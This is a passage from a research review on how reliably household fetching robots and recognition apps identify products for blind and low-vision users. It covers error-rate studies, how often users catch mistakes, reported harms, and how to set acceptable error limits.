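| Drain cleaner | Another cleaning liquid | Tag that works near liquids |
| Refilled jar of powder | Another powder | Tag that the user updates at each refill |
| Tomato soup | Mushroom soup | Camera, if nobody has a relevant allergy |
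| Shampoo | Conditioner | Camera, with a rubber band for the user |
| Mug, towel or hairbrush | Another harmless object | Camera |

The division also has to account for what is stored next to each item. Suppose the user asks for vinegar, which is harmless, and the robot grasps a bottle of drain cleaner from the same shelf. If the robot reads the drain cleaner's tag, it can stop. But if it fails to read the tag, it cannot tell the drain cleaner from an untagged bottle of vinegar. It should therefore hand over a bottle from that shelf only after reading the requested item's tag. The vinegar then needs a tag too, unless the user keeps it in a different cupboard.

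## How often recognition fails under household conditions

A camera is enough for soup, shampoo and towels only if the robot recognises them reliably in the user's own rooms. Some engineers expect better models to become that reliable with little help from checks, questions or tags. Others expect errors to persist wherever the light is poor or two products look alike. To settle this, researchers would need to measure *F*, the share of requests that end in a false success, in many homes. The closest evidence comes from photographs that blind people took, a robot that scanned a shelf in a museum, and simulated robot arms.

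### Photographs that people could still identify

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg and colleagues tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of household products from the VizWiz collection. Of these, 729 had no visible flaw, and the other 1,130 had at least one, mostly blur, bad framing or a product rotated more than 45 degrees.

Four researchers wrote down the product, brand and variety in each picture, for example kidney beans, Great Value and light red. They judged all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had produced each one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave these details and added nothing that changed the meaning. This standard is much stricter than CIDEr, the score used in the captioning studies described earlier.

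| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur and rotation (75) | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation (132) | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 beat Molmo by 12 percentage points on the clean photographs and by 39 on the flawed ones, so a test on clean product pictures would have missed most of the difference. GPT-4.1 did worst on pictures that were both blurred and rotated, but there were only 75 of these, so its true score on such pictures could easily be ten points higher or lower.

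The researchers kept a photograph only if at least three of five crowdworkers could describe it, and they excluded any product that they themselves could not identify. The models therefore failed on pictures that contained enough information for a person to identify the product, which leaves room for models to improve. But the selection also removed the worst photographs, on which even a perfect model would have to guess or abstain.

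These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better, but it is hard to guess from their scores on other tasks how much better they read blurred labels. A newer model that made half as many errors as GPT-4.1 would still get one flawed photograph in eight wrong.

### What blur does to the odds

Flaws often occur together, so Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each one. This method works with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Their regression covers all four models and takes GPT-4.1 as the baseline. For an upright picture of a package with no rounded label or large panel of text, GPT-4.1's chance *p* of being right follows

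ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 3.64 − 2.14*B* − 1.86*M* + 1.19*BM*,

where *B* is 1 if the picture is blurred and 0 if not, and *M* does the same for misframing.

With neither flaw, the odds of a correct answer are e^3.64, or about 38 to 1, which is an accuracy of 97 per cent. Blur multiplies those odds by e^−2.14, or 0.12, which lowers them to about 4.5 to 1 and the accuracy to 82 per cent. The error rate rises about sevenfold, from 2.6 to 18 per cent.

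If a blurred picture is also misframed, accuracy falls to 70 per cent. It would fall to 41 per cent without the last term in the formula, so misframing does less damage to a blurred picture than to a sharp one, probably because blur has already removed some of the detail that bad framing would cut off. A regression on GPT-4.1's answers alone gives blur a somewhat larger effect, lowering accuracy from 98 to 79 per cent, and again gives about 70 per cent for both flaws together.

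Blur also tends to remove the details a robot needs to fetch the right item. The models often still recognised a large brand name but missed the small print, such as the flavour, which may be the only difference between two cans from the same maker.

### Why a wrong caption is not always a wrong can

An error rate of 25 per cent on flawed pictures doesn't mean that a robot would bring the wrong item a quarter of the time. Missing details count as errors in the score, but a robot given a caption that leaves out the variety could look again or ask. Even a plainly wrong caption may only make the robot pass over an item.

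Garg and colleagues show a blurred image of a can of kidney beans, which GPT-4.1 identified correctly. Gemini described it as sliced strawberries, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chilli. If the user had asked for kidney beans, each of these mistakes would have caused a missed detection. Llama's answer could have caused a false success only if the user had wanted tomato soup.

A model that cannot read a label tends to name a plausible product, so its wrong answers probably match the request more often than if they were spread evenly over thousands of products. Three of the models called a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero "Pepsi Zero", and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero. In a home that stocks both Sprite and Pepsi, the "Pepsi Zero" error could lead a robot to bring the wrong drink, even if it relied on a majority vote among the four models.

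A robot's task is also easier, because it only has to decide which of four cans is tomato soup, whereas these models had to name a product out of everything on sale. The robot can compare the cans with one another, and the user may have told it which soups are in the house. *F* could therefore be well below the caption error rate for most items, and closest to that rate for similar-looking items with blurred labels.

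The round shape of a can seems to matter little, since rounded labels had no significant effect in the regression. A large panel of text, such as a nutrition table, cut the odds of a correct answer by 43.5 per cent across the four models. A can is therefore harder to identify when such a panel faces the camera, and if the panel doesn't name the product, the robot has to turn the can.

### From a phone camera to a robot's cameras

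A blind person with a phone usually photographs one item close up, often while holding it. Garg and colleagues excluded pictures that showed several products. A robot has to start from further away, with many products in view, so some of the faults in its pictures are different.

A robot should at least frame its pictures better, since it can measure where an object lies in the image and move the camera. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this would improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 75 per cent of the 1,043 photographs that had no flaws other than blur, bad framing or rotation. If a robot removed the framing errors, and each picture was then identified as often as those that had only its remaining flaws, accuracy would rise to about 81 per cent. If software also turned every picture upright, accuracy would reach about 87 per cent.

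Nearly all the remaining errors in this estimate come from blur. A robot that stops before taking a picture can hold a camera steadier than most people, which matters most in dim rooms. But stopping for every picture would slow the search, so a designer may accept some blur while the robot looks around if it takes a sharp picture before it grasps anything.

Held objects and nearby furniture can also block a robot's cameras. In *ASC*, Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged Spot robot to find objects in furnished rooms, pick them up and put them away. When Spot held an object, the object blocked its gripper camera. When Spot stood close to a table or counter, the furniture often blocked its front cameras. The researchers therefore had the robot put objects down without using any images.

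It is harder for a fetching robot to check the identity of an item, such as a can, once it has lifted it. The gripper camera is close enough to read small print, but the can blocks its view. The robot would have to hold the can up to another camera, and a low robot without a head camera might not have one in the right place.

An arm can also help by moving a camera to find the object. Spot's built-in grasping function often failed if the object was more than about 80 centimetres from the gripper or behind other things, so Yokoyama and colleagues trained the arm to search for the object and centre it in the gripper camera first. The robot succeeded in 59 of 60 runs in a flat and a laboratory, using the name of each object and the approximate positions of the furniture. That is an impressive result for finding and moving objects in real rooms, but the robot was tidying up, which is a different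 task from telling two similar products apart.

### A robot that scanned a shelf 122 times

In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024) measured how often a real robot's detector failed on a small set of known objects. They worked with Pepper, a human-shaped robot, at a museum in Vienna. In each of three rounds, 31 participants arranged six objects, including glue, a measuring tape and a multimeter, on shelves. Pepper then scanned the shelves and reported where each object was. If the participant said the report was wrong, Pepper moved to the side and scanned again.

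Of the 122 scans, 58 contained at least one error, even though the conditions favoured the robot. The researchers had trained the detector on 11 objects and kept the six that it detected most reliably in that room, and each report combined several images from about ten seconds of scanning.

The detector missed an object 69 times, and in six of these cases another object hid it completely. Excluding those six, it found 91.3 per cent of the objects, ranging from 84.4 per cent for a package of glue to 100 per cent for the multimeter. At the overall rate, if misses were independent, it would miss at least one object in about 42 per cent of scans for six objects. Someone who asks for a single object should expect a missed detection less often, about one time in eleven.

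The more dangerous errors were far fewer. The robot put an object in the wrong place four times and reported an object that was not there seven times, a marker in five cases and pliers in two. The detector had learned both objects, but neither was among the items participants arranged. If a user had asked for the marker, the robot could have gone to the wrong object and announced success.

Participants deliberately caused some of the difficulty because they grew curious about what Pepper could recognise. They placed one object partly in front of another 3 times in the first round and 10 times in the third, while the number of participants who met an error rose from 11 to 17. But objects on household shelves often overlap anyway. The camera images also had some motion blur, because Pepper had to move its head up and down to cover the shelves.

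Frijns and colleagues also checked whether participants noticed the errors. All of them could look at the shelves and compare them with the robot's report, which came by speech, on a tablet or both. In 72 of 93 interactions, participants correctly identified the errors or recognised that there were none. In another 12, they reported only a different kind of problem, such as the robot failing to understand their speech. In the remaining nine, their judgement was wrong or inaccurate, and five of those followed a report by speech alone. One participant accepted a spoken report that left out three of the six objects.

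In seven of the 72 cases, participants told the robot that its report was right and mentioned the mistake only on the questionnaire. A robot that learned from these answers would have stored seven wrong reports as correct. The participants were sighted and had the shelves in front of them, so their results are weak evidence of how many errors a blind user would catch by touch.

### Alphabet soup on a simulated table

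Pepper did not pick anything up. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests the robustness of models that control robot arms, though only in simulation. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. The benchmark builds on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. Many models now complete the original LIBERO tasks nearly every time.

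The researchers devised 42 changes to the tasks, 22 made before the robot starts and 20 while it is moving. They then ran 17 control models on eight tasks. Without changes, the models succeeded between 63.8 and 98.5 per cent of the time. Average success rates fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 per cent with changes made beforehand, and to between 35.3 and 81.8 per cent with changes made during the task.

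Many of these changes, such as a delay in the arm's commands, have nothing to do with recognition. The most informative results for fetching come from the part of the benchmark in which the arm picks up a named object. The table gives the median, lowest and highest scores of the 17 models on that part.

| Change | Middle score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects added | 98% | 33–100% |
| Blur, noise or a similar image fault | 98% | 38–100% |
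| Lighting changes for a while | 98% | 73–100% |
| Something partly hides the object | 97% | 0–100% |
| Similar objects added | 68% | 12–98% |
| Object moved or turned | 30% | 0–100% |
| Two objects swapped | 3% | 0–97% |
| Object replaced by another version | 0% | 0–75% |

Unrelated clutter made little difference to most models, but similar objects lowered the median score by about 30 points. The arm has to make much the same grasp in both cases, so most of this drop probably comes from choosing the wrong object. The best model still succeeded 98 per cent of the time with similar objects present, which suggests that a control model can work reliably among them.

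Blur had a much smaller effect here than in the product photographs, probably because a model can tell a few familiar objects apart by colour and shape, without reading any text. The lighting results are also only mildly reassuring, since a temporary change in brightness is easier to handle than a kitchen with the lights off.

Three models failed every time something partly hid the object. One was a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had no wrist camera. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 70 per cent of the time, presumably because the second camera could see past the obstruction.

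The worst results came when an object had moved, swapped places with another or changed its appearance. Some models reached for the place where the object usually stood, even after someone had removed it. Some also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. The researchers caution that this does not prove that the models had memorised their training tasks. The pattern is still worrying for this use, because people often ask for help when an object is not in its usual place. If two cans have swapped places, a robot that reaches for the old position can pick up the wrong one, even if its grasp is perfect.

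Robots such as OpenGuide and RoboFind use a separate recogniser to locate the object, which should protect them from this mistake, so the low scores for moved objects probably exaggerate the problem for them. The scores for similar objects are more relevant, since a separate recogniser also has to choose between look-alikes.

Changes can be much harder to handle in combination. Five models each scored between 70 and 99 per cent when the researchers changed either the fit between an object and its container or the colour of an object. When they made both changes at once, no model scored above 13 per cent. But blur and misframing together did less harm than expected from their separate effects. There is therefore no general rule for estimating how a robot will do in a room that is both dim and untidy, and it has to be tested there.

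The researchers gave π0.5, one of the better models, ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks that included five kinds of change. This training raised its average success on new tasks with the same kinds of change from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent, mostly because it got better at avoiding obstacles. Success with moved objects rose only from 61.9 to 68.8 per cent, and with a shifted camera from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. These results support the view that the right examples can improve robustness, but only in part, because recognition seems to have improved less than movement.

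### Wrong objects and failed grasps

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* scores each attempt as a success or a failure, so a dropped can counts the same as a wrong one, although the two are very different for a blind user. Suppose two robots each complete 80 of 100 requests. The first drops the item 18 times and brings the wrong one twice, while the second drops it twice and brings the wrong one 18 times. They have the same success rate, but *F* is 2 per cent for the first and 18 per cent for the second.

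None of the assistive robot tests described earlier gives *F* for a robot that has to recognise, grasp and hand over an item. GuideFetch's software had each object's identity from the start, and RoboFind and OpenGuide have no arm.

### Changes that someone makes on purpose

Adversarial changes matter less in a home, where an attacker would first need access to the cupboard or the packaging. But ordinary packaging can cause similar mistakes. Molmo labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk as "Horizon Organic", and Garg and colleagues think it relied on the word "organics" and ignored the carton's design, which is quite different from Horizon's. A can of mushroom soup that advertises the maker's tomato soup could mislead a robot in the same way. It makes sense to include such packages in household tests and leave deliberate attacks to the security testing that any robot with a camera and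 a network connection needs.

### A test that would settle the question

The decisive test would take place in the homes of blind and low-vision people, with their own products and usual lighting. Researchers would not tidy the shelves or switch on lamps. Participants would ask for items as they normally do, and about half of the requests would be for items with a look-alike nearby. Some requests would be for items that are not in the house, because a robot that never reports that it can't find an item will eventually bring the wrong one.

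A sighted observer would stay silent during each trial and record whether the robot brought the right item, brought a wrong one, said "not found" or failed to grasp the item. For each "not found", the observer would also note whether the item was there. Results for look-alikes should be reported separately, because a combined figure could obscure them among hundreds of easy trials with mugs and towels.

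The test would have to be large. If a robot makes no false successes in *n* independent requests, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A robot would need about 300 look-alike requests without a wrong item to show that *F* is under 1 per cent for look-alikes, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1 per cent. RoboFind ran 20 searches, OpenGuide 48 trials and Spot 60 runs. Requests in the same kitchen are also not fully independent, because they share the same light and cans, so 300 requests in one home would be much weaker evidence than 300 spread over thirty homes.

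The researchers should save all the images, with the participants' consent, so that they can run new models on them without returning to the homes. They should also show sighted people the images from each failed request and ask them to find the right item. If people can find it, a better recogniser might remove the error. Otherwise, a better recogniser will not help, and the robot needs another view or a code, or must ask the user a question.

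## What happens to an error the user cannot see

At any error rate, the harm depends on whether the user notices the wrong item in time. Leaving the final check to the user works only if *c*, the share of false successes that the user catches, is high. People who favor putting tags on critical items expect *c* to be low where a mistake could do the most harm. Nobody appears to have measured *c* for a fetching robot, but researchers have measured how many of a phone app's errors blind people catch while holding the product.

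### Fifteen products and an app that was often wrong

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) had 12 blind and low-vision people test the URCam app in their own homes. Three had no sight, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind, which usually leaves some useful sight. They all used the same 15 packaged products, several of which looked alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or apricot and mango sparkling water from the same maker.

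The researchers had trained URCam's neural network on 3,375 photographs that blind people had taken of these products. For each new photograph, the network divided a total confidence of 1 among the 15 products. The app named the most likely one unless its confidence was below 0.4 or the entropy was above 2.0, in which case it said "Don't know". Entropy measures how widely the confidence is spread:

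−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₅ log *p*₁₅),

where *p*₁ is the confidence in the first product, and so on. It is zero when all the confidence is in one product.

Participants picked up the products in random order, photographed each one and listened to the app's label. After a "Don't know", they took more photographs, most often turning the product to show another side, until the app named something. They then said whether the label was right and how certain they were. Everyone went through all 15 products twice.

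The app's labels were right 76 per cent of the time. The table shows the average number of labels per person. (The published averages add up to 29.5, not 30.)

| App's label | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

On average, participants caught 49 per cent of the app's errors. They accepted an average of 25.5 labels each, of which 3.67 (about 14 per cent) were wrong. If they had accepted every label, about 24 per cent would have been wrong.

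Participants rarely rejected a correct label, and about four in five of the labels they rejected were wrong. So if a user says a can is the wrong one, the robot should look again instead of repeating its answer.

A user's acceptance is much weaker evidence, even when the user feels sure, so asking "are you sure?" would do little to help a robot detect its errors. Participants were certain or very certain about 90 per cent of the correct labels they accepted, but also about 84 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures imply that about 14 per cent of the labels accepted with certainty were wrong, compared with about 21 per cent of those accepted with some doubt.

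Practice did not help much either. Participants caught 51 per cent of the errors in the first round and 46 per cent in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They decided faster in the second round, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

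### How far the result carries over

The test had only 12 participants, who differed widely, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The test also differed from daily life in ways that could have raised or lowered the average. Participants had heard the list of 15 products and had to judge every label, which probably made them more alert than usual. When Hong and Kacorri asked them about the apps they already used, they said in 9 of 20 cases that they never checked the answers. However, the products were not their own, so they had no rubber bands to feel for and no memory of where each can stood.

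URCam's network is also far behind current vision-language models, which would probably read the word "Diet" in many of the photographs that URCam got wrong. But fewer errors do not make people better at noticing the ones that remain. There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model. The closest study, by Chen and colleagues, used models from 2024 and 2025. When participants had a single description of each image, they correctly pointed out only seven false claims in 45 attempts. They found more than half of the claims they marked as unreliable short on detail, so they may well have missed descriptions that were detailed but wrong. However, they had no objects to touch, and the images were deliberately difficult.

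A diary study shows that newer models can gain people's trust while still making mistakes. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app based on GPT-4o. They rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. In the group's earlier study, which used an older captioning model, satisfaction was 2.76.

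The app's first description of a photograph was usually accurate, scoring 2.9 out of 3 on average. But 22.2 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect, and 34.6 per cent of those about text and graphics contained something false. Some of these errors were subtle, such as a dose of 100 milligrams instead of 200. Participants had used these conversations to identify medicines and confirm doses. *WanderGuide* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a robot that guides blind people through buildings. Errors appeared in 28.6 per cent of the robot's scene descriptions, compared with 60.3 per cent of its answers in conversation. A user who asks a robot for more detail about a label may therefore get an answer that is less reliable than the first.

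When errors become rare, users also have fewer chances to learn what those errors are like. In tests of *NaviNote* (2026), a system that gives blind and low-vision people spoken information about places, the researchers found that one answer in 605, about the identity of a statue, was both made up and believed by the participant. That rate is excellent for a tour, but it would be more worrying in a robot that fetches pills.

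People also miss errors in speech recognition. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier experiment in which 12 blind and 12 sighted people overlooked more than half of the errors when they had no visual cues. Users may therefore miss about half of a system's errors more because they have nothing to compare its output with than because of blindness or one old recogniser. At the start of a fetch, for example, a user may not notice when a robot repeats a request for tomato soup as "potato soup".

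### Where the camera and the hand fail together

Hong and Kacorri attribute many of the missed errors to products of the same kind that share shape, texture and weight. One participant easily noticed when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because the broth moved more like a liquid. Another participant noticed a mistake with the two flavours of sparkling water only after the app had called both cans apricot. If a robot brings only one can, the user cannot catch the mistake by comparing two results.

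URCam's "Don't know" rule also handled look-alikes poorly. If the network gave Coca-Cola a confidence of 0.55 and Diet Coke 0.45, the higher value would be above 0.4, and the entropy would be below 2.0 because only two products shared the confidence. The app would then say "Coca-Cola", although the network had rated Diet Coke almost as likely. The rule worked better when the confidence was spread over many products, as it might be in a very blurred picture. A rule based on the gap between the two most likely products would have caught this case.

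The camera and the hand thus tend to fail on the same items. Halving *F*, the rate of false successes, halves the number of undetected errors only if *c* stays the same, and *c* depends on which errors remain.

The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. The original recogniser makes 100 false successes in 1,000 fetches. In half of these, the two confused products feel different, and in the other half they feel alike. The user catches 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, so *c* is 50 per cent, close to what Hong and Kacorri found. Two improved recognisers each make half as many errors, one mainly by confusing fewer products of different shapes and the other mainly by reading labels better.

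| In 1,000 fetches | Original | Better at shapes | Better at labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item that feels different | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong item that feels alike | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All false successes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Undetected errors | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Share caught by the user (*c*) | 50% | 26% | 74% |

The two improved recognisers have the same *F*, but one leaves nearly three times as many undetected errors as the other. Developers should therefore concentrate on the confusions that users cannot detect by touch, even if others are more common or more embarrassing in a demonstration. Verification likewise helps the user most when it compares the can with its look-alikes.

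Some people with low vision can also check by looking. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an outdoor app that marks objects for people with low vision, all the participants noticed recognition errors by comparing the marks with what they could see. One saw that the app had marked a drink bottle on the ground as a pole. They may have missed other errors, and the small print on a pill bottle is much harder to see than a pole. Researchers should report *c* separately for people with no sight, because an average over both groups would make the check look safer for them than it is.

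Users can sometimes catch an error they cannot see because they know the subject. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, caught an AI tool's measurement mistake this way. But the study also points out that people often turn to AI when they have no other way to check, which is when trusting it is riskiest. People who use a fetching robot will be in this position less often, because they will also ask for items they could recognise by touch, such as mugs and shoes. But touch will not help them check whether the robot has brought the right one of two bottles that feel identical.

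A user may also not know there is anything to check. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) asked ten blind and low-vision people to model objects in clay from spoken descriptions, with researchers acting as an AI assistant. The descriptions gave participants a good general impression, but not enough to specify changes, because they never asked about some features they did not know existed. Similarly, a user who does not know that the pharmacy now supplies a second strength in the same bottle has no reason to ask about the dose.

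### Why a wrong label is easy to believe

People judge an answer partly by whether it makes sense. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people's conversations with AI about images, found that participants generally trusted text that fitted their expectations but wanted more confirmation for things like medicine labels.

People may also find an explanation for an answer that does not fit. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave 14 Twitter posts with automatic captions to six people with little or no sight. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that the wording showed how confident the software was.

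In one post, Hillary Clinton urged people to disprove the idea that their best days were behind them. The photograph showed her walking on to a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the skateboarder might be an old man, which would explain the message. This participant had said that she trusted the captions only half the time and normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have shared this one. People's accounts of their own checking are therefore not a reliable guide to *c*.

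MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some heard how likely a caption was to be right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others heard how likely it was to be wrong. When the caption did not fit the post, people who heard the second wording trusted the caption less, at 1.8 on a three-point scale compared with 2.0. Giving the likelihood in words instead of numbers made no significant difference. When the caption fitted the post, neither wording changed people's trust.

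That last result is discouraging for fetching robots, because in a false success the robot always announces the item the user asked for, such as tomato soup, when it has brought something else. If people react to these announcements as they did to Twitter posts, a general warning that the robot may be wrong will do little. Naming the alternative, as in "this could also be the mushroom soup", might work better because the user then knows what to check for.

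Stronger measures may be unpopular. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites an experiment in which the designs that most reduced crowdworkers' overreliance on AI were also the ones they liked least. Requiring the user to examine every can before the robot releases it might catch more errors, but the user might then switch the check off.

### Harms that people report

Most of the evidence on harm comes from *It's trained by non-disabled people*, in which Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 people. The answers are self-reports about apps, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also leave out errors that nobody discovered.

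The most serious risk is bodily harm. One person said an app had given medicines completely different names from those on the packets. Another became suspicious because a prescription was lasting too long, and called the pharmacy. A third noticed an error because the app named a medicine they had never had. If it had named another medicine from the same cupboard, this person might not have noticed.

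Despite such errors, 39 of the 86 people (45 per cent) said they would rely on AI alone, always or most of the time, to read a medicine label, and 32 said the same about allergy information. More than half rarely or never checked AI descriptions of products with a sighted person. The respondents were mostly well educated and regular users of these tools, so they may not represent all blind and low-vision people.

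One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, and she said he would probably have needed an injection if a mistake like this had led him to eat the wrong fruit. Nobody was hurt, and this error would only have kept him from eating safe pears. The reverse mistake, identifying peaches as pears, would be dangerous, and she might not notice it because the two cans may well feel the same.

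Practical harm is usually milder. Apps mistook garlic powder for turmeric and agave nectar for maple syrup, either of which could spoil a meal. People may not even count such mistakes as errors. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said that an app sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not wrong enough to call it an error. A robot's maker would therefore undercount false successes if it relied on complaints.

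Some errors cause social harm because other people notice them first. One respondent to the survey used a lotion that an app had mistaken for another variety, and it left white marks on their skin until somebody mentioned it. The woman in MacLeod and colleagues' study thought her friends would have been angry if she had accidentally shared a political post. A robot that fetched the wrong shirt or served a guest the wrong drink could cause similar embarrassment.

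The remaining harm is a loss of trust or independence. Another participant in that study said his confidence had suffered after he heard how wrong some captions had been. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites research in which some visually impaired people said they would put a navigation aid away after an error, without working out whether the aid was at fault. Some respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey went back to human help or talking labels for critical products. That is sensible for medicines, where the risk is real. But if someone stops using a robot altogether because it brought one wrong bottle, they also lose its help with mugs and towels, which it may identify well.

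### What changes when a robot acts on the label

A fetching robot has already chosen an object, picked it up and carried it across the house by the time its user can question the label, whereas an app names an object before its user does anything with it. Sakib and colleagues describe the same problem in software agents, where an error in the second of ten steps can carry through to the end without the user knowing. Calling a sighted volunteer does not help once the software has sent a message or confirmed a payment.

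Recognition errors are riskier when a robot puts items away than when it fetches them, because the user can still reject a fetched can before opening it. If the robot mistakes mushroom soup for tomato and puts it in the tomato soup's usual place, the user may not discover the error until weeks later, when they take the can without the robot's help. The error also makes the user's memory of where things are less reliable, and that memory is one of the few checks that don't depend on the camera.

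The delivery may also seem to confirm that the item is right. In Hong and Kacorri's test, participants picked up products at random, so they had no particular reason to expect one label over another. A person who has asked for tomato soup expects tomato, and may take the robot's return as a sign that it succeeded. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving people the same wrong cans, either in response to a request or with only a spoken label, and comparing how many they reject in each case.

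A robot could also catch some errors that an app's user would miss. It can remember what it has recognised before, so it could notice that it has identified both cans of sparkling water as apricot although the user bought two different flavours. It could then examine both cans again before handing either over.

None of these studies documents an injury from a fetching robot that brought the wrong item, but none of them put such a robot in a blind person's home. Even in homes, injuries may be hard to trace. A person who feels ill after taking the wrong tablet may blame their illness, the medicine they meant to take or their own memory, and never suspect the robot. If the robot saved a picture of each medicine it fetched, a pharmacist could at least find out afterwards which bottle it was.

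## What error rate is low enough

A robot that brings the right item 95 per cent of the time may be safe enough for one user and dangerous for another. This success rate does not reflect how often a person uses the robot or how many of its mistakes that person would notice. It also counts "not found" and bringing the wrong pills as equal failures.

A more useful quantity is the number of wrong items a year that the user takes to be right:

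*E* = *R* × *F* × (1 − *c*)

Here *R* is the number of requests a year. As before, *F* is the rate of false successes and *c* is the share of them that the user catches.

### From a percentage to a year of fetches

Someone who makes 10 requests a day makes 3,650 a year. If 5 per cent end in a false success, the robot brings about 183 wrong items. Participants in the test by Hong and Kacorri missed 51 per cent of an app's errors. A user who missed the same share would accept about 93 wrong items a year, or almost two a week. If only 0.1 per cent of requests ended in a false success, the user would accept about two a year.

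The table repeats the calculation for medicines and mugs. It assumes that the user notices 99 per cent of wrong mugs by touch and never notices a wrong medicine in an identical bottle.

| Requests | *F* | Share the user misses | Undetected errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day, mixed items | 5% | 51% | 93 |
| 10 a day, mixed items | 0.1% | 51% | 1.9 |
| 3 a day, medicines | 5% | 51% | 28 |
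| 3 a day, medicines | 0.1% | 51% | 0.6 |
| 3 a day, medicines in identical bottles | 0.1% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 3 a day, mugs | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

A robot that brings the wrong mug 5 per cent of the time and one that brings the wrong medicine 0.1 per cent of the time each leave roughly one undetected error every two years, if the user misses half of the medicine errors. The mug error means drinking coffee from somebody else's mug, while the medicine error means taking the wrong tablet, so a single limit on *E* cannot suit both.

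A user may find one undetected medicine error every two years tolerable, but a manufacturer with 10,000 such customers would cause about 5,600 errors a year.

### Errors that fall on a few items or a few people

The 5 and 51 per cent in the first example are averages. The two rates are not independent, because look-alike items tend to have both a high *F* and a low *c*. In the following invented example, one request in ten is for a look-alike item.

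| | Look-alikes | Everything else | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 365 | 3,285 | 3,650 |
| *F* | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| Share caught (*c*) | 10% | 64% | 49% |
| Undetected errors a year | 46 | 47 | 93 |

The total is still 93, but half of the undetected errors now come from look-alikes, which make up a tenth of the requests. Applying the overall averages to the look-alikes would give about 9 undetected errors, but there are 46.

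An average error rate across many homes can hide a much higher rate in a few of them. If 1,000 people each ask a robot for a medicine three times a day, and *F* is 0.1 per cent, each of them might get the wrong bottle about once a year. But the average would be the same if 999 of them never got the wrong bottle and one person always did, perhaps because two bottles on that person's dim shelf have labels that differ by a single digit. That person would take the wrong tablets three times a day until somebody noticed, which is usually far more dangerous than one wrong dose. Manufacturers should therefore publish the error rate in the worst homes as well as the average.

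### How much testing a claim needs

In tests of RoboFind by Liu and colleagues, one search in 20 ended in a false success. The obvious estimate of *F* is 5 per cent, but a sample of 20 leaves a wide range of possible values. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs between two extremes. At the lower end, a robot would make one or more errors in 20 trials only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.13 per cent.

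At the upper end, it would make no more than one error in 20 trials only 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 24.9 per cent.

The user who makes 10 requests a day and misses 51 per cent of the errors would have about 2 to 460 undetected errors a year across this range.

A lower error rate takes more trials to demonstrate. As with the household test described earlier, showing with 95 per cent confidence that *F* is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent trials without a wrong item, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One wrong item raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

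For trials that share a home, and so are not independent, statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of trials in each home and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results within a home are. Take 3,000 requests for look-alike items, spread over 100 homes with 30 requests each. If *ρ* is 0.1, they are worth only about 770 independent trials. Even without any errors, they would show only that *F* is below about 0.4 per cent.

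A new version of the recogniser may make different errors, so the manufacturer cannot assume the old test result still holds after an update. It can run the new software on saved images, but these do not show where the updated robot would have driven or pointed its camera.

### A limit for each kind of item

The formula also works in reverse. If a user would accept at most *A* undetected errors a year with a certain kind of item, the highest acceptable rate of false successes is

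*F* = *A* / (*R* × (1 − *c*)).

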